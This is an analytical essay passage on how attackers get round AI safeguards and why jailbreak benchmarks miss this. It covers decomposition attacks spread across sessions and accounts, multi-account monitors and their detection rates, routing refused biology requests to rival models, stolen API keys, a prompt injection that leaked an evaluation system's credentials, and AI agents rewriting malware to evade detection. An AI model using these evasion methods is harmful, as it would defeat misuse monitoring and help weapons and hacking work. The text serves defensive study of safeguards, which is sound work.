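By May 2026, hackers were often telling the model it was a senior security expert and inventing a research project for it, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*. Google calls this "a simple form of prompt injection".

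In these cases, state-backed groups met refusals and jailbroke models to get around them. This is evidence against the strongest version of the complaint about technique, that jailbreak tests examine something real attackers don't do. But the jailbreaks Google describes are simple excuses that take little expertise to invent, unlike the universal jailbreaks that take experts dozens of hours to find. If simple excuses work, an adversary has no reason to put in that effort.

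The sample is skewed, as it was with the phishing pages that Apruzzese and colleagues examined. Google can report only on the groups it caught, and a group with a subtler jailbreak may be harder to catch. Blocking the simple excuses can also block honest users, because a real contestant would send the same requests. Google says it has strengthened Gemini and its classifiers against such attacks, but it does not say how many honest users they now turn away.

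### The method a year later

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic found that GTG-1002's operating model had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. This is partly because anyone can now download software that does much of what GTG-1002's orchestration layer did. In May 2026, Google reported that a suspected China-linked group was using two such tools against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform.

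One of the groups in Anthropic's report, GTG-20006, appears to work for Russian intelligence. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and took a particular interest in military drones. It also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. AI ran much of the operation, including the phishing and the sorting of stolen data. When security products began to detect the group's malicious software, AI agents rewrote it until it evaded them. The human operators stepped in mainly to adjust the instructions for these workflows.

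Anthropic explains in detail what GTG-20006 did, but says little about how the group got past Claude's refusals. It says more about GTG-87001, a group in northern Yemen that used Claude Code in place of human software engineers for three weapons programmes, including a guided rocket and a ballistic missile. The group ran several instances of Claude at once, one to write code, another to do research and a third to review the code. It hid what the software was for and split the work so that no single session revealed the whole purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many requests but let others through.

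The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. But the group had already built simulation software it could use without Claude by the time Anthropic banned its accounts.

The most useful comparison is a less prominent case in which an Iranian actor, GTG-30006, used Claude to build tools for spying on people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. When the actor broke the work into fragments and spread them over later, smaller sessions, Anthropic's safeguards "performed less consistently". A test made up only of openly malicious requests would have recorded the 90 percent refusal rate and missed the weakness the actor exploited. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the fragments, so we don't know how much the rates differed.

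Some misuse needs little disguise. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to find intermediaries and draft requests for quotes, in order to get goods with military uses into Russia despite trade controls. Anthropic says such activity is hard to identify because each request seems mundane.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they cannot show how common decomposition is among all the people who misuse Claude. The most automated operations are also not necessarily the most damaging, since Anthropic says people directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. It found no malicious hacking with its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and points to their additional safeguards, but it can only count the misuse it detects.

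### Measuring decomposition

Researchers had shown that decomposition could work before GTG-1002 used it. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt combined a capable model that refused harmful requests with a weak model that did not. One task was to write a program with a deliberate security flaw. The capable model did the harder but harmless part, writing a secure program, and the weak model then added the flaw.

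The researchers tried this on 300 combinations of a programming problem and a flaw. Using Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded 43 percent of the time, while neither model exceeded about 3 percent alone. The benefit depended heavily on the weak model. Opus raised Mixtral 8x7B's success rate only from 25 to 31 percent, so an attacker who already had Mixtral gained little. The exact percentages are less reliable than the large gap in the first pairing, because GPT-4 judged the results and Claude had written the problems.

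Claude did nothing wrong in this experiment. It wrote secure code for someone who asked for it, and the result would have been the same even if it refused every request it should refuse.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, compared decomposition with jailbreaks. They wanted questions that weak models could not answer and guarded models would refuse, since otherwise an attacker would need neither method. They generated 4,800 candidates and ended up with 50 multiple-choice biology questions. For the decomposition attack, a small unguarded model split each question into harmless-looking ones, put those to the guarded model, and used the replies to choose an answer. Every attack could make up to twelve requests per question.

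| Correct answers to forbidden questions | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Best decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Decomposition had a large advantage only against GPT-5, which resisted jailbreaks best. GPT-5 refused nearly all of the original questions but answered 48 percent of the smaller ones. Against the other three models in the table, the best jailbreak did as well as decomposition or slightly better. These results suggest that better refusals may push attackers towards decomposition.

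The GPT-5 figures overstate how much the attacker learned. They count a refusal as a wrong answer, but someone guessing among four options would be right about a quarter of the time. The fairer comparison is with the small model working alone, which scored close to chance. Decomposition roughly doubled that score. This is a substantial gain, but it is weak evidence of help with laboratory work because the questions were multiple-choice.

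The researchers also found that decomposition did worse than asking the strong model directly when the model would have answered anyway. An adversary therefore has reason to use it only when the model would otherwise refuse, and even then a lie that persuades the model to take on the whole task may work better.

### Watching more than one session

If each request looks harmless, a developer has to examine many of them together. The 2025 benchmark by Brown and colleagues shows how much this can help. They measured how often detectors rated a random harmful request as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. A standard classifier scored 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on the pieces of decomposed questions. Training it on examples of both attacks raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

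The researchers then built a detector that kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and judged them as a group. This raised the score from 0.71 to 0.86 with a larger model as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the small trained classifier. Attackers could still cause many false alarms by burying the harmful requests among harmless ones.

That detector assumes the attacker keeps to one account. Partly in response to GTG-1002, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, tested an attack that uses several. An open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, supervised the attack and gave pieces of it to separate instances of the stronger GPT-5.2, describing each piece as ordinary engineering work. With this setup, gpt-oss-120b solved between 37 and 40 percent of a set of difficult hacking exercises, none of which it could solve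 alone. A standard monitor, which examines one session at a time, nearly always caught attacks split into pieces within a single session but caught this attack only about 20 percent of the time.

The researchers' own monitor groups similar requests from different accounts and sends a group to a language model for review once it contains enough suspicious requests. They tested it on simulated traffic with 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any part of it. The new monitor caught 66 percent of campaigns, while a standard monitor caught 55 percent. Both wrongly refused 1.47 percent of harmless conversations. In a separate comparison, the new monitor caught attacks about 30 percent earlier.

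This is a real but modest improvement. At that rate, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would wrongly refuse 14,700 of them. A large service probably also has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and the monitor's advantage shrank as the share of harmless traffic grew. But the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people trying to break it reused variants of the same attack across accounts.

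A monitor can miss attacks even when it sees everything. Azarafrooz built two sets of 54 scenarios, one of which included attacks designed to be invisible within any single session. A judge that saw one session at a time caught about half as large a share of attacks on that set as on the other. So did a judge that received the complete log of every session, even though the log fitted easily into its memory. The share fell less for a judge that received only the 50 most suspicious fragments. The test was small and used only Claude models as judges, but it suggests that choosing what to examine may matter more than seeing everything.

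A monitor also has to raise the alarm before data is stolen, but not so early that it interrupts work that may be innocent. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 simulated transcripts. The monitors they proposed scored 0.95 at recognising decomposition, on a measure where 0.5 is chance. But every monitor did poorly on decomposition when an alarm counted only if it came after the agent had first committed to something harmful and before it had finished the job. Anthropic recognised GTG-1002's campaign only after the group had broken into some of its targets.

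All these monitors also need to tell which requests belong together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports tests with 91 tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same kinds of help. In these tests, defences had to link requests to the same actor to reliably stop decomposition without placing an unacceptable burden on honest users. A developer can also monitor only the models it runs. According to Morris, in *Chinese Hackers Are Running AI Inside Stolen Networks*, Google has found hackers installing open-weight models on cloud networks they have broken into, where no AI company can see the requests.

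## A platform that sent refused biology requests to other models

The hackers in the Claude Code campaigns lied to the model or divided their work to get Claude to do it. A user whose request is refused can also take it to another company's model. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a service that did this automatically for biologists. The case is one of five in the report's section on biology, and Anthropic believes no company had published such evidence from its own platform before.

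### The service and its fallback

In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked every exchange connected with a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed gain-of-function research, which alters an organism genetically to give it a new or stronger property, on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. The researchers appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic investigated despite the blocks because it was concerned about the combination of the subject and the institute.

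Such requests normally came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, in regions where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform's developers disguised where the traffic came from and used a service with zero data retention, which kept no record of users' conversations. They regarded the scientists as customers who were sensitive to Claude's refusals, so they built a fallback that sent requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them.

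A jailbreak test would have counted the blocked requests as failed attacks. That would have been accurate, since the classifier did block them. But the scientists didn't need a jailbreak or even have to look for another model, because the platform sent their refused requests to one. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that Anthropic did not say which model took the requests or whether it answered them. We therefore know that the classifier's refusals moved these users to another model, but not how much help they lost.

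### After the bans

Anthropic banned the accounts in May, worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed the traffic, and shared its findings with the other affected AI companies and government authorities. The platform's operator regained access within days. Within weeks, the operator was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions registered under new identities, and the scientists were still reaching Claude through partners that kept no data.

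The developers then changed the service to send biology requests to more permissive models. Before releasing the change, they ran an automatic test that sent the platform requests Claude normally refuses. The test failed if any of them reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code, which the developers had described as a way to reduce excessive refusals. A biology classifier had little to flag, since the task was to write routing software.

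To write such a test, the developers had to know roughly what Claude refuses. Red-teamers collect the same information to find gaps in a classifier, but these developers used it to avoid the classifier. That may also make misuse harder to notice, because a classifier cannot flag a request it never receives, and Anthropic's investigation began with a blocked request. A company that only counted blocked requests could mistake a drop in that number for an end to the misuse.

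The classifier had stopped the grant application, but the chikungunya research continued, and Claude helped edit its written results, which described the changes to the virus mainly as losses of function rather than gains. Anthropic doesn't say whether the scientists chose that wording to avoid the classifier. The editing probably gave them little scientific help, and a judge looking for dangerous instructions might have found nothing to mark as a jailbreak.

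### How good is the next model?

Displacement, in which an adversary who is blocked on one path moves to another, also occurs in building security. With AI models, how much it matters depends on how good the replacement model is.

Suppose a strong model answers half of a user's forbidden requests. A rival answers 60 percent of them, but its answers are worth only 80 percent as much. The user gets an average value of 0.50 per request from the strong model and 0.48 from the rival. If better safeguards cut the strong model's rate from 50 percent to 1 percent, the user switches to the rival and loses only 4 percent of the value. If the rival's answers were worth just 20 percent as much, the user would get 0.12 and lose 76 percent. The strong model's jailbreak score improves fiftyfold in both situations. (These numbers are invented.)

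In Anthropic's second case, a researcher in an unsupported region spent several weeks and thousands of messages on a study of how avian influenza adapts to mammals. The researcher did all of this work with Claude Sonnet 4 and, after Anthropic retired that model, Haiku 4.5, both in Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic credits the classifiers on its stronger models with keeping the researcher on the weaker ones. It estimates that Claude gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design, far less than a stronger model could have given.

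This case is a good argument for testing classifiers, because the researcher might have gotten much better help from the stronger models if their classifiers had been weak. However, Anthropic doesn't describe any blocked attempts by the researcher on those models. The researcher may have used the weaker ones for another reason, such as price.

A case outside biology gives more direct evidence of motive. The Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable by distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Fable's safeguards degraded the attempt, and Zhipu gave up. Anthropic observed Zhipu employees switching to its older Opus 4.6 and to another US company's leading model "expressly because they assessed the safeguards were weaker". Because one of the replacements was a leading model, Zhipu may not have lost much by switching.

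Users who want a capable model without a provider's restrictions also have better options than they once did. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that the open-weight model Kimi K3 ranked fourth on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in the summer of 2026. But a general ranking is a poor guide to a model's ability in virology. The chikungunya platform's developers went to some trouble to keep using Claude for the requests it would answer, so they or their customers presumably found it better for at least some work.

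Anthropic also has a fallback, described in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). When a biology request triggers Fable 5's classifier, the request goes to Opus 5, which has less biological capability. This limits misuse only to the extent that Opus 5 is less useful to a dangerous user.

The evidence is mixed on whether Opus 5 is less capable in biology than Mythos 5, the model on which Fable 5 is based. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, the model scored 0.59 on a set of virology questions with images, while Mythos 5 scored 0.56 and human experts averaged 0.22. The gap was wider on a 24-hour protein-design project. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 requested designs, while an early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 in one run and none in another, partly because it got stuck checking its own work. This is part of why Anthropic judges Opus 5 less capable of replacing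 rare experts. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not run such experiments at scale, so a safeguard used by the public depends partly on a comparison of three runs.

### A model on the actor's own network

The chikungunya platform still needed at least one company's model to answer its requests. GTG-17002, a China-based defence researcher, had a model that no AI company could withdraw. The researcher used Claude to build about 16 software modules for electronic warfare and for deciding which of an opponent's air defences to suppress first. Partway through, the researcher changed the software's default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan.

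GTG-17002 also ran a model on an internal network and connected the software to it. Anthropic banned the accounts it could link to the actor. It doesn't report what the internal model did or whether Claude's refusals had led the actor to install it. The case is therefore evidence that a capable actor had an alternative to Claude ready, but only weak evidence that safeguards drove the actor to use it.

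In Mali, a consultant used Claude as the main engineer for a phone-surveillance system built for the state intelligence service. The finished system ran entirely on local models. Anthropic banned the consultant, which ended Claude's help with the design but did not affect the system already in use.

A jailbreak score for Claude might help predict which parts of these projects Claude would refuse to build. It doesn't help predict what the local models do once the software is running, when the actor no longer needs Claude.

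### Work the classifier allowed

In the three remaining biological cases, the researchers had no need of another model because Claude helped them. The table compares all five.

| Research | Model that helped | What the classifier did | How a jailbreak test would score it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya | Possibly a competitor's model; Claude later edited results | Blocked the sensitive requests | Failed attack |
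| Avian influenza | Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 | Blocks such work on stronger models | Failed attack on stronger models |
| Orthopoxviruses | Opus 5 | Allowed the grant application | No attack to score |
| Venom toxins | Claude, version not given | Allowed most of the work | No attack to score |
| Redesigned toxins | Claude, version not given | Allowed most of the work | No attack to score |

The third case involved a reseller that gave more than a dozen unrelated customers access to Claude through one account. One customer had Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and experimental design. The application was about how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. The classifier did not block it because it focused explicitly on weakening a virus. Anthropic notes that the same knowledge could help someone preserve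 or strengthen a virus. Opus 5's system card is dated 24 July 2026, and the report covers activity up to August, so this customer had access to the model within weeks of its release.

In the fourth case, a state-supported researcher built a catalogue of venom toxins and software for optimising them. The stated aim was to find painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines, but the catalogue also covered targets linked to paralysis. The fifth researcher redesigned toxins for a national programme and told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. Anthropic banned both researchers for using Claude from unsupported regions, which it could do without first deciding whether the biology was dangerous.

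Anthropic says the classifier worked as designed in the toxin cases. It is meant to keep novices from getting help with known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The Opus 5 system card distinguishes this danger from a second one, in which a well-resourced team uses a model in place of rare experts to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 could pose the first danger but not the second, and chose the model's protections on that basis.

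The researchers in these cases were trained scientists, and several had state support. They therefore resemble the second kind of user far more than the novice assumed in tests for universal jailbreaks.

Adding such requests to a jailbreak benchmark would not solve the problem. Someone would have to decide whether help with a venom catalogue counts as harmful. If it does, Claude's score gets much worse, and the developer can improve it by refusing people looking for painkillers in venom. If it doesn't, the benchmark again has nothing to measure. As with the hackers who posed as security testers, the user's intent may not be clear from the conversation alone.

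### Scientists or weapon-makers?

Nobody outside Anthropic can check much of this account. The company withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries. It calls them working scientists and writes, "We do not assert that they intended harm."

Experts who commented on the cases disagree about how sinister they are. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the report before its release. Weber called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told Volz that the company did not know whether the chikungunya research was meant for a weapon, but that he found gain-of-function work at a military institution concerning.

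Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that the pathogens in these cases already threaten public health, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. The US military also funds research on infectious diseases, he added. He said the scientists' efforts to hide might point to a secret programme, but they might equally have wanted the best tools for their careers.

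Koblentz's caution fits the published evidence better than Weber's certainty, since Anthropic has released nothing that would settle what the scientists intended. Their intent matters more for predicting what a weapons programme would do than for the evidence about displacement, because the platform's software would have rerouted an honest scientist's request the same way as a weapon-maker's. A scientist who only wants help with a grant may accept whichever model answers, while a weapons team might spend weeks on a jailbreak to reach the strongest one, or avoid foreign models altogether for fear of exposure.

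Anthropic also chose which five cases to describe. It examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and the company did not say how many were worrying. It has an interest in reporting that its own classifier works and that a competitor's model is more permissive, but it also reported details that embarrass it, as it did in its account of GTG-1002.

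### Vetting users as well as requests

Anthropic concludes from the toxin cases that no classifier can both allow the beneficial research and prevent the harmful research. It argues that "the only safe way" to offer its strongest biological capabilities is through trusted-user programmes, which check who people are and where they work before relaxing restrictions. Classifiers would still restrict the most dangerous material.

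Blocking all of biology has serious drawbacks. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost every biology request. Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a swift backlash from AI researchers because questions were rerouted to an older model. In August, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85 percent in its own testing. This mainly helped people with everyday health or classroom questions. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* reports that professional biologists and chemists still had to use Opus models.

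Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a programme, developed with the US government, that gives vetted life scientists access to Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser restrictions on their work. Access was limited to US organisations at first. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes a parallel programme for security professionals, with three levels of access so that a team can apply for the one that suits its work.

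Vetting handles dual-use requests better than a classifier can, because the same request can get a different answer depending on who sends it. It would do less about the chikungunya platform, because researchers in unsupported regions cannot join the vetting program and have as much reason as before to go through a reseller. They can also turn to a competitor that doesn't vet its users, or to an open-weight model. Anthropic says other companies have taken similar steps, which should help if the models that remain open to everyone are much weaker.

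The programmes also depend on seeing what users do. The September report argues that providers need to retain some data to identify misuse. But Anthropic allowed eligible business customers to use Fable 5.1 without any data retention until a replacement arrangement was ready. Under the replacement, customers store the conversations on their own cloud systems and, by default, carry out any human review themselves. This protects an honest company's secrets, but a customer who secretly resells access would be reviewing its own misconduct.

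An ordinary jailbreak test starts from an account that already has access, so it cannot measure how well vetting works. To do that, a tester would have to apply with false credentials or use a vetted customer's account without permission. Buyers of stolen access keys already use ordinary accounts this way.

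## Access through a contractor and through stolen keys

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from the public because of its hacking ability. A small group of outsiders reportedly began using it the same day. They did not need a jailbreak, because one of them was a contractor with permission to use Anthropic's models.

### A guess at the model's location

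Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations so they could fix their software before attackers had a comparable tool. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports 12 launch partners, including Anthropic, and around 40 other organisations.

Most of what is known about the incident comes from Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), which relied on one unnamed person and on documents its reporters had seen. The group belonged to a private channel on the chat service Discord, whose members hunt for information about unreleased models. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* includes Bloomberg's explanation of how they got in. The unnamed person had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models and still had permission to use them. The group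 guessed where Mythos was online from the format Anthropic had used for other models, which they knew from a data breach at Mercor, a startup that helps AI developers train their models. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, the hackers who breached Mercor got in through LiteLLM, a tool that connects software to many companies' models.

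Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no evidence that the activity had affected its own systems or spread beyond the vendor's. As of late April, according to VKTR, Anthropic had not said how the group got in, whether it had cut off the group's access, or whether anyone had used the model's hacking abilities. It does not appear to have published any findings since.

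The group very probably had access to Mythos, because it gave Bloomberg's reporters screenshots and a live demonstration. How it used the model is less certain, because that account depends on a participant's word. The participant told Bloomberg that the group avoided requests about hacking and gave Mythos tasks like building simple websites so that Anthropic would not notice the group. The participant also claimed that the group could use many other unreleased Anthropic models.

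If the group did stick to websites, a classifier for dangerous requests would have had nothing to flag. Anthropic could have caught them only by checking who was sending the requests and whether that person should have had access to this model. Jailbreak tests don't measure these checks or vetting.

Security professionals considered the method ordinary. In IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), the analyst Jeff Brown calls it "supply chain 101 wearing an AI costume", and IANS argues that Anthropic should have anticipated it. In Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (2026), David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, says a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access.

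Lindner's argument relies on the same arithmetic as repeated jailbreak attempts. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each authorised person has a one in 10,000 chance of letting an outsider in over a year, independently of the others. With 500 people, the chance of at least one leak is about 5 percent. With 5,000, it is 39 percent. Extending a restricted programme to more defenders therefore makes a leak more likely, even if the developer vets every newcomer as carefully as the first. Lindner also said that China must already have the model, but his only evidence was how easily the Discord group got it.

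### What a stolen key is worth

The Discord group had an insider, but criminals without one can steal an API key, the credential that lets software use a model at the key owner's expense. Anyone who copies the key can send requests as if they were the owner. Session tokens, which keep people logged in, can be stolen and used in much the same way.

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic says that customers most often expose keys by accident, in public code, mobile apps, websites and chatbots, and that criminals search these places continuously. Brokers buy the keys and supply resellers, who use each one until its allowance runs out and then replace it. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a similar black market and found that thieves regularly took keys from two open-source platforms popular in countries where the government censors the internet.

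Some resellers steal from their customers. GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, offered cheap access to Claude but secretly sent the requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' Anthropic credentials, which the group sold to other resellers. Someone else could therefore end up using the account of a buyer who was trying to get around Anthropic's restrictions.

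Anthropic says an attacker can resell a stolen key, use it for computing power that the victim pays for, and disguise their activity, which appears under the victim's name.

The biggest problem for safeguards is that a stolen key makes the attacker look like a legitimate customer. Monitors that group a user's requests to detect decomposition rely on each account belonging to one user. With a stolen key, the attacker's requests are mixed with those of an honest company, and an attacker with several keys can spread the work over several companies. If the provider disables a key, it interrupts the victim's business, and the attacker can switch to another key.

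GTG-50029, a lone French-speaking hacktivist, used stolen keys for a month in the spring of 2026 to target European political parties, media, think-tanks and their software suppliers. A purpose-built program searched public containers (packaged software that anyone can download) for exposed keys, checked that they worked, and rotated among them so that the traffic blended in with the owners'. The hacktivist got inside at least 14 of the 42 targets that Anthropic tracked. At one campaign-management platform, AI agents collected about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The hacktivist then published a dark-web search engine that let anyone look up people affiliated with the targeted movement by name.

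GTG-50014 is Anthropic's label for suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. One affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for credentials. When affiliates found AI keys in a victim's systems, they switched to using those keys for their own attacks. Over about three weeks with one stolen key, they broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity platform and continued attacking a nonprofit. The attacker who broke into the retailer would at first have looked to Anthropic like the customer who owned the key.

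These attackers used Claude for criminal hacking, so they still had to deal with its refusals. The same safeguards normally apply whether a key is stolen or used by its owner. But a stolen key removes most of the penalty for getting caught, because the attacker loses somebody else's account. Jailbreak tests that count successes per attempt leave out this penalty, although it largely determines how many attempts an attacker can make.

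### The actor who wanted an unreleased model

GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal who had previously robbed hotel-booking and financial companies, hid malicious instructions in material that an AI vendor's automated evaluation system processed. The system followed them and disclosed its credentials, including keys to several providers' models. This was a prompt injection, the attack that GPT-Red practises, used here to steal access to other models.

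The actor switched to the stolen keys and kept attacking. A follow-on campaign targeted about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, using the same method with small changes for each. The stated aim was to reach an unreleased Claude model. The actor tried more than a dozen routes, and Anthropic says that all of them failed and that its own systems were never compromised.

A professional criminal attacked about thirty companies and failed to get an unreleased model, while a group of enthusiasts apparently got one using the permissions a contractor had through their job and a good guess. These cases suggest that a tester who models only technical skill will misjudge who can get in. Two cases cannot show that insiders are the easiest path, and Anthropic may have tightened its controls between them.

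Both routes also involved AI testing, since the contractor had access in order to evaluate models and GTG-50020 stole keys from an evaluation system. To get more outside testing, developers have to give more outsiders access, often to models that are not yet public. This is a reason to control testers' access closely rather than to test less.

### Xanthorox and the business case for a jailbreak

Google Threat Intelligence Group found that Xanthorox, an underground toolkit for writing malware and phishing messages, ran on several commercial AI products, including Gemini, connected by open-source tools. Its sellers had advertised it as a private AI that ran on its own servers, where no provider could refuse its requests or close its accounts. Google says such services rely on jailbroken commercial models and that criminals struggle to build models of their own.

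Xanthorox supports the usual argument for testing universal jailbreaks, which is that one skilled person can supply many unskilled people. Its seller has to answer requests from many customers, and so has good reason to want a jailbreak that works on every request.

The seller also needs a steady supply of accounts or keys. Google says that large-scale misuse requires keys and that this demand feeds the black market, but it does not say that Xanthorox's keys were stolen. Google disabled the accounts and projects behind Xanthorox on its own platform. A better refusal rate and faster bans would each have hurt the business, and how much either one helps depends on the other. A jailbreak that takes fifty attempts may be useless if Google bans accounts within an hour, but those attempts take very little money if stolen keys are cheap and last three weeks.

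The finding dates from late 2025. Stronger open-weight models have come out since, so a seller would now find it easier to provide what was advertised.

### Stealing the model itself

A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behavior, no longer needs an account and can use the model without restrictions or monitoring. RAND (2024) studied how attackers might steal weights and how developers could stop them. Training a frontier model takes enormous amounts of data and computing power, but a thief needs only the model's architecture, which they may be able to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run it. RAND put the running cost at the time at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

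RAND's catalogue of attack routes is a useful contrast to a list of jailbreaks because RAND screened each entry for realism. The catalogue includes routes with evidence of successful use against a real digital system, routes that most of the experts who commented considered new but likely, and a few that several experts said states had used in secret. RAND also estimated which of five classes of attacker, ranked by resources and skill, could carry out each route.

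RAND's estimates are rough. It interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them staff at frontier AI companies, but most commented on only a minority of the routes, and the published scores are rounded averages of their opinions. Most of the evidence that a route works comes from attacks on other kinds of systems. RAND counted only one known leak of a leading model, "and arguably two", referring to models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

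Distillation, the method Zhipu tried on Fable, has since become another way to copy a model, though it captures only part of the original's ability. It requires no break-in. In 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group saw no direct attacks on frontier models by the state-backed hackers it tracks, but it saw frequent attempts at distillation. One campaign sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to try to copy its reasoning.

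Adversaries might also spy on the people who build the models. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) mentions that a Saudi national was arrested in October 2026, accused of bugging a conference room that OpenAI's executives used. The accusation is unproven. A bug would not capture model weights, but it might reveal enough about a company's staff and security to help someone trying to steal them.

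Neither RAND's work on weight theft nor the Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy of biological safeguards covers attacks with stolen keys. RAND excluded the misuse of legitimate APIs, and the taxonomy covers misuse by people with legitimate access. The hacktivist stole no weights and had no legitimate access. Each scope is sensible for its own study, but a developer who relied on both would still have no estimate of how easily an attacker can use the model through a customer's account.

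### Who tests the ways in?

Outsiders do test these paths, sometimes under the same kind of programme that rewards jailbreaks. In October 2026, the cybersecurity startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours, according to a Washington Post story cited by Tangermann. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary details and messages between staff. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had first spent days attacking Anthropic's own software without success, then turned to business software that Anthropic buys from other companies.

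Cathedral met a strong barrier and looked for a weaker one, as an intruder would, and in this respect its test was more realistic than most jailbreak tests. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the Post's story, adds that Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme and did not reach model weights, the code of the AI systems or customers' conversations with Claude. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the result and breaking some of the programme's rules. Alex Stamos, a security chief at another AI company who reviewed the findings for the Post, considered the problem serious and said Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

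Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. Cathedral says it viewed as little data as possible, so the test does not show whether a real intruder could have reached a model in the time available.

Bounties can also attract adversaries. Anthropic reports that one ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have collected legitimate payments of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the affiliate had also robbed and extorted. The affiliate apparently read other people's bounty reports to help choose attacks.

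Inside the companies, red teams and safeguards researchers work on jailbreaks, security teams protect accounts and weights, and threat intelligence teams investigate people who misuse the models. Google Threat Intelligence Group says that Google's AI developers "work closely" with the other teams, and that it uses what it learns from attackers to strengthen Gemini and its classifiers. Anthropic also uses its investigations to improve its safeguards. But neither company's account includes a test in which one team tries to reach a harmful result by whichever route is easiest.

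Such a test would matter most where a developer offers the same model with two sets of safeguards, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos. In an invented example, an attacker has a 2 percent chance of getting a particular piece of help from the public version. The attacker has a 5 percent chance of getting into a vetted customer's account, where the less restricted version answers such requests 60 percent of the time, so the account route succeeds 3 percent of the time. If the developer halves the public version's jailbreak rate to 1 percent, an attacker who takes the better route still has a 3 percent chance. To get real numbers, a developer would need its security team to estimate the chance of getting into an account and its red team to attack the version that vetted customers use.

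## OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of its own open-weight model

A stolen key works only until the provider disables it, but anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it on their own machines, where the developer can't see the requests or withdraw the model. In August 2025, OpenAI released two such models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Its researchers had first retrained the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, which they called malicious fine-tuning, and measured how dangerous it became.

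### Refusals that the user can remove

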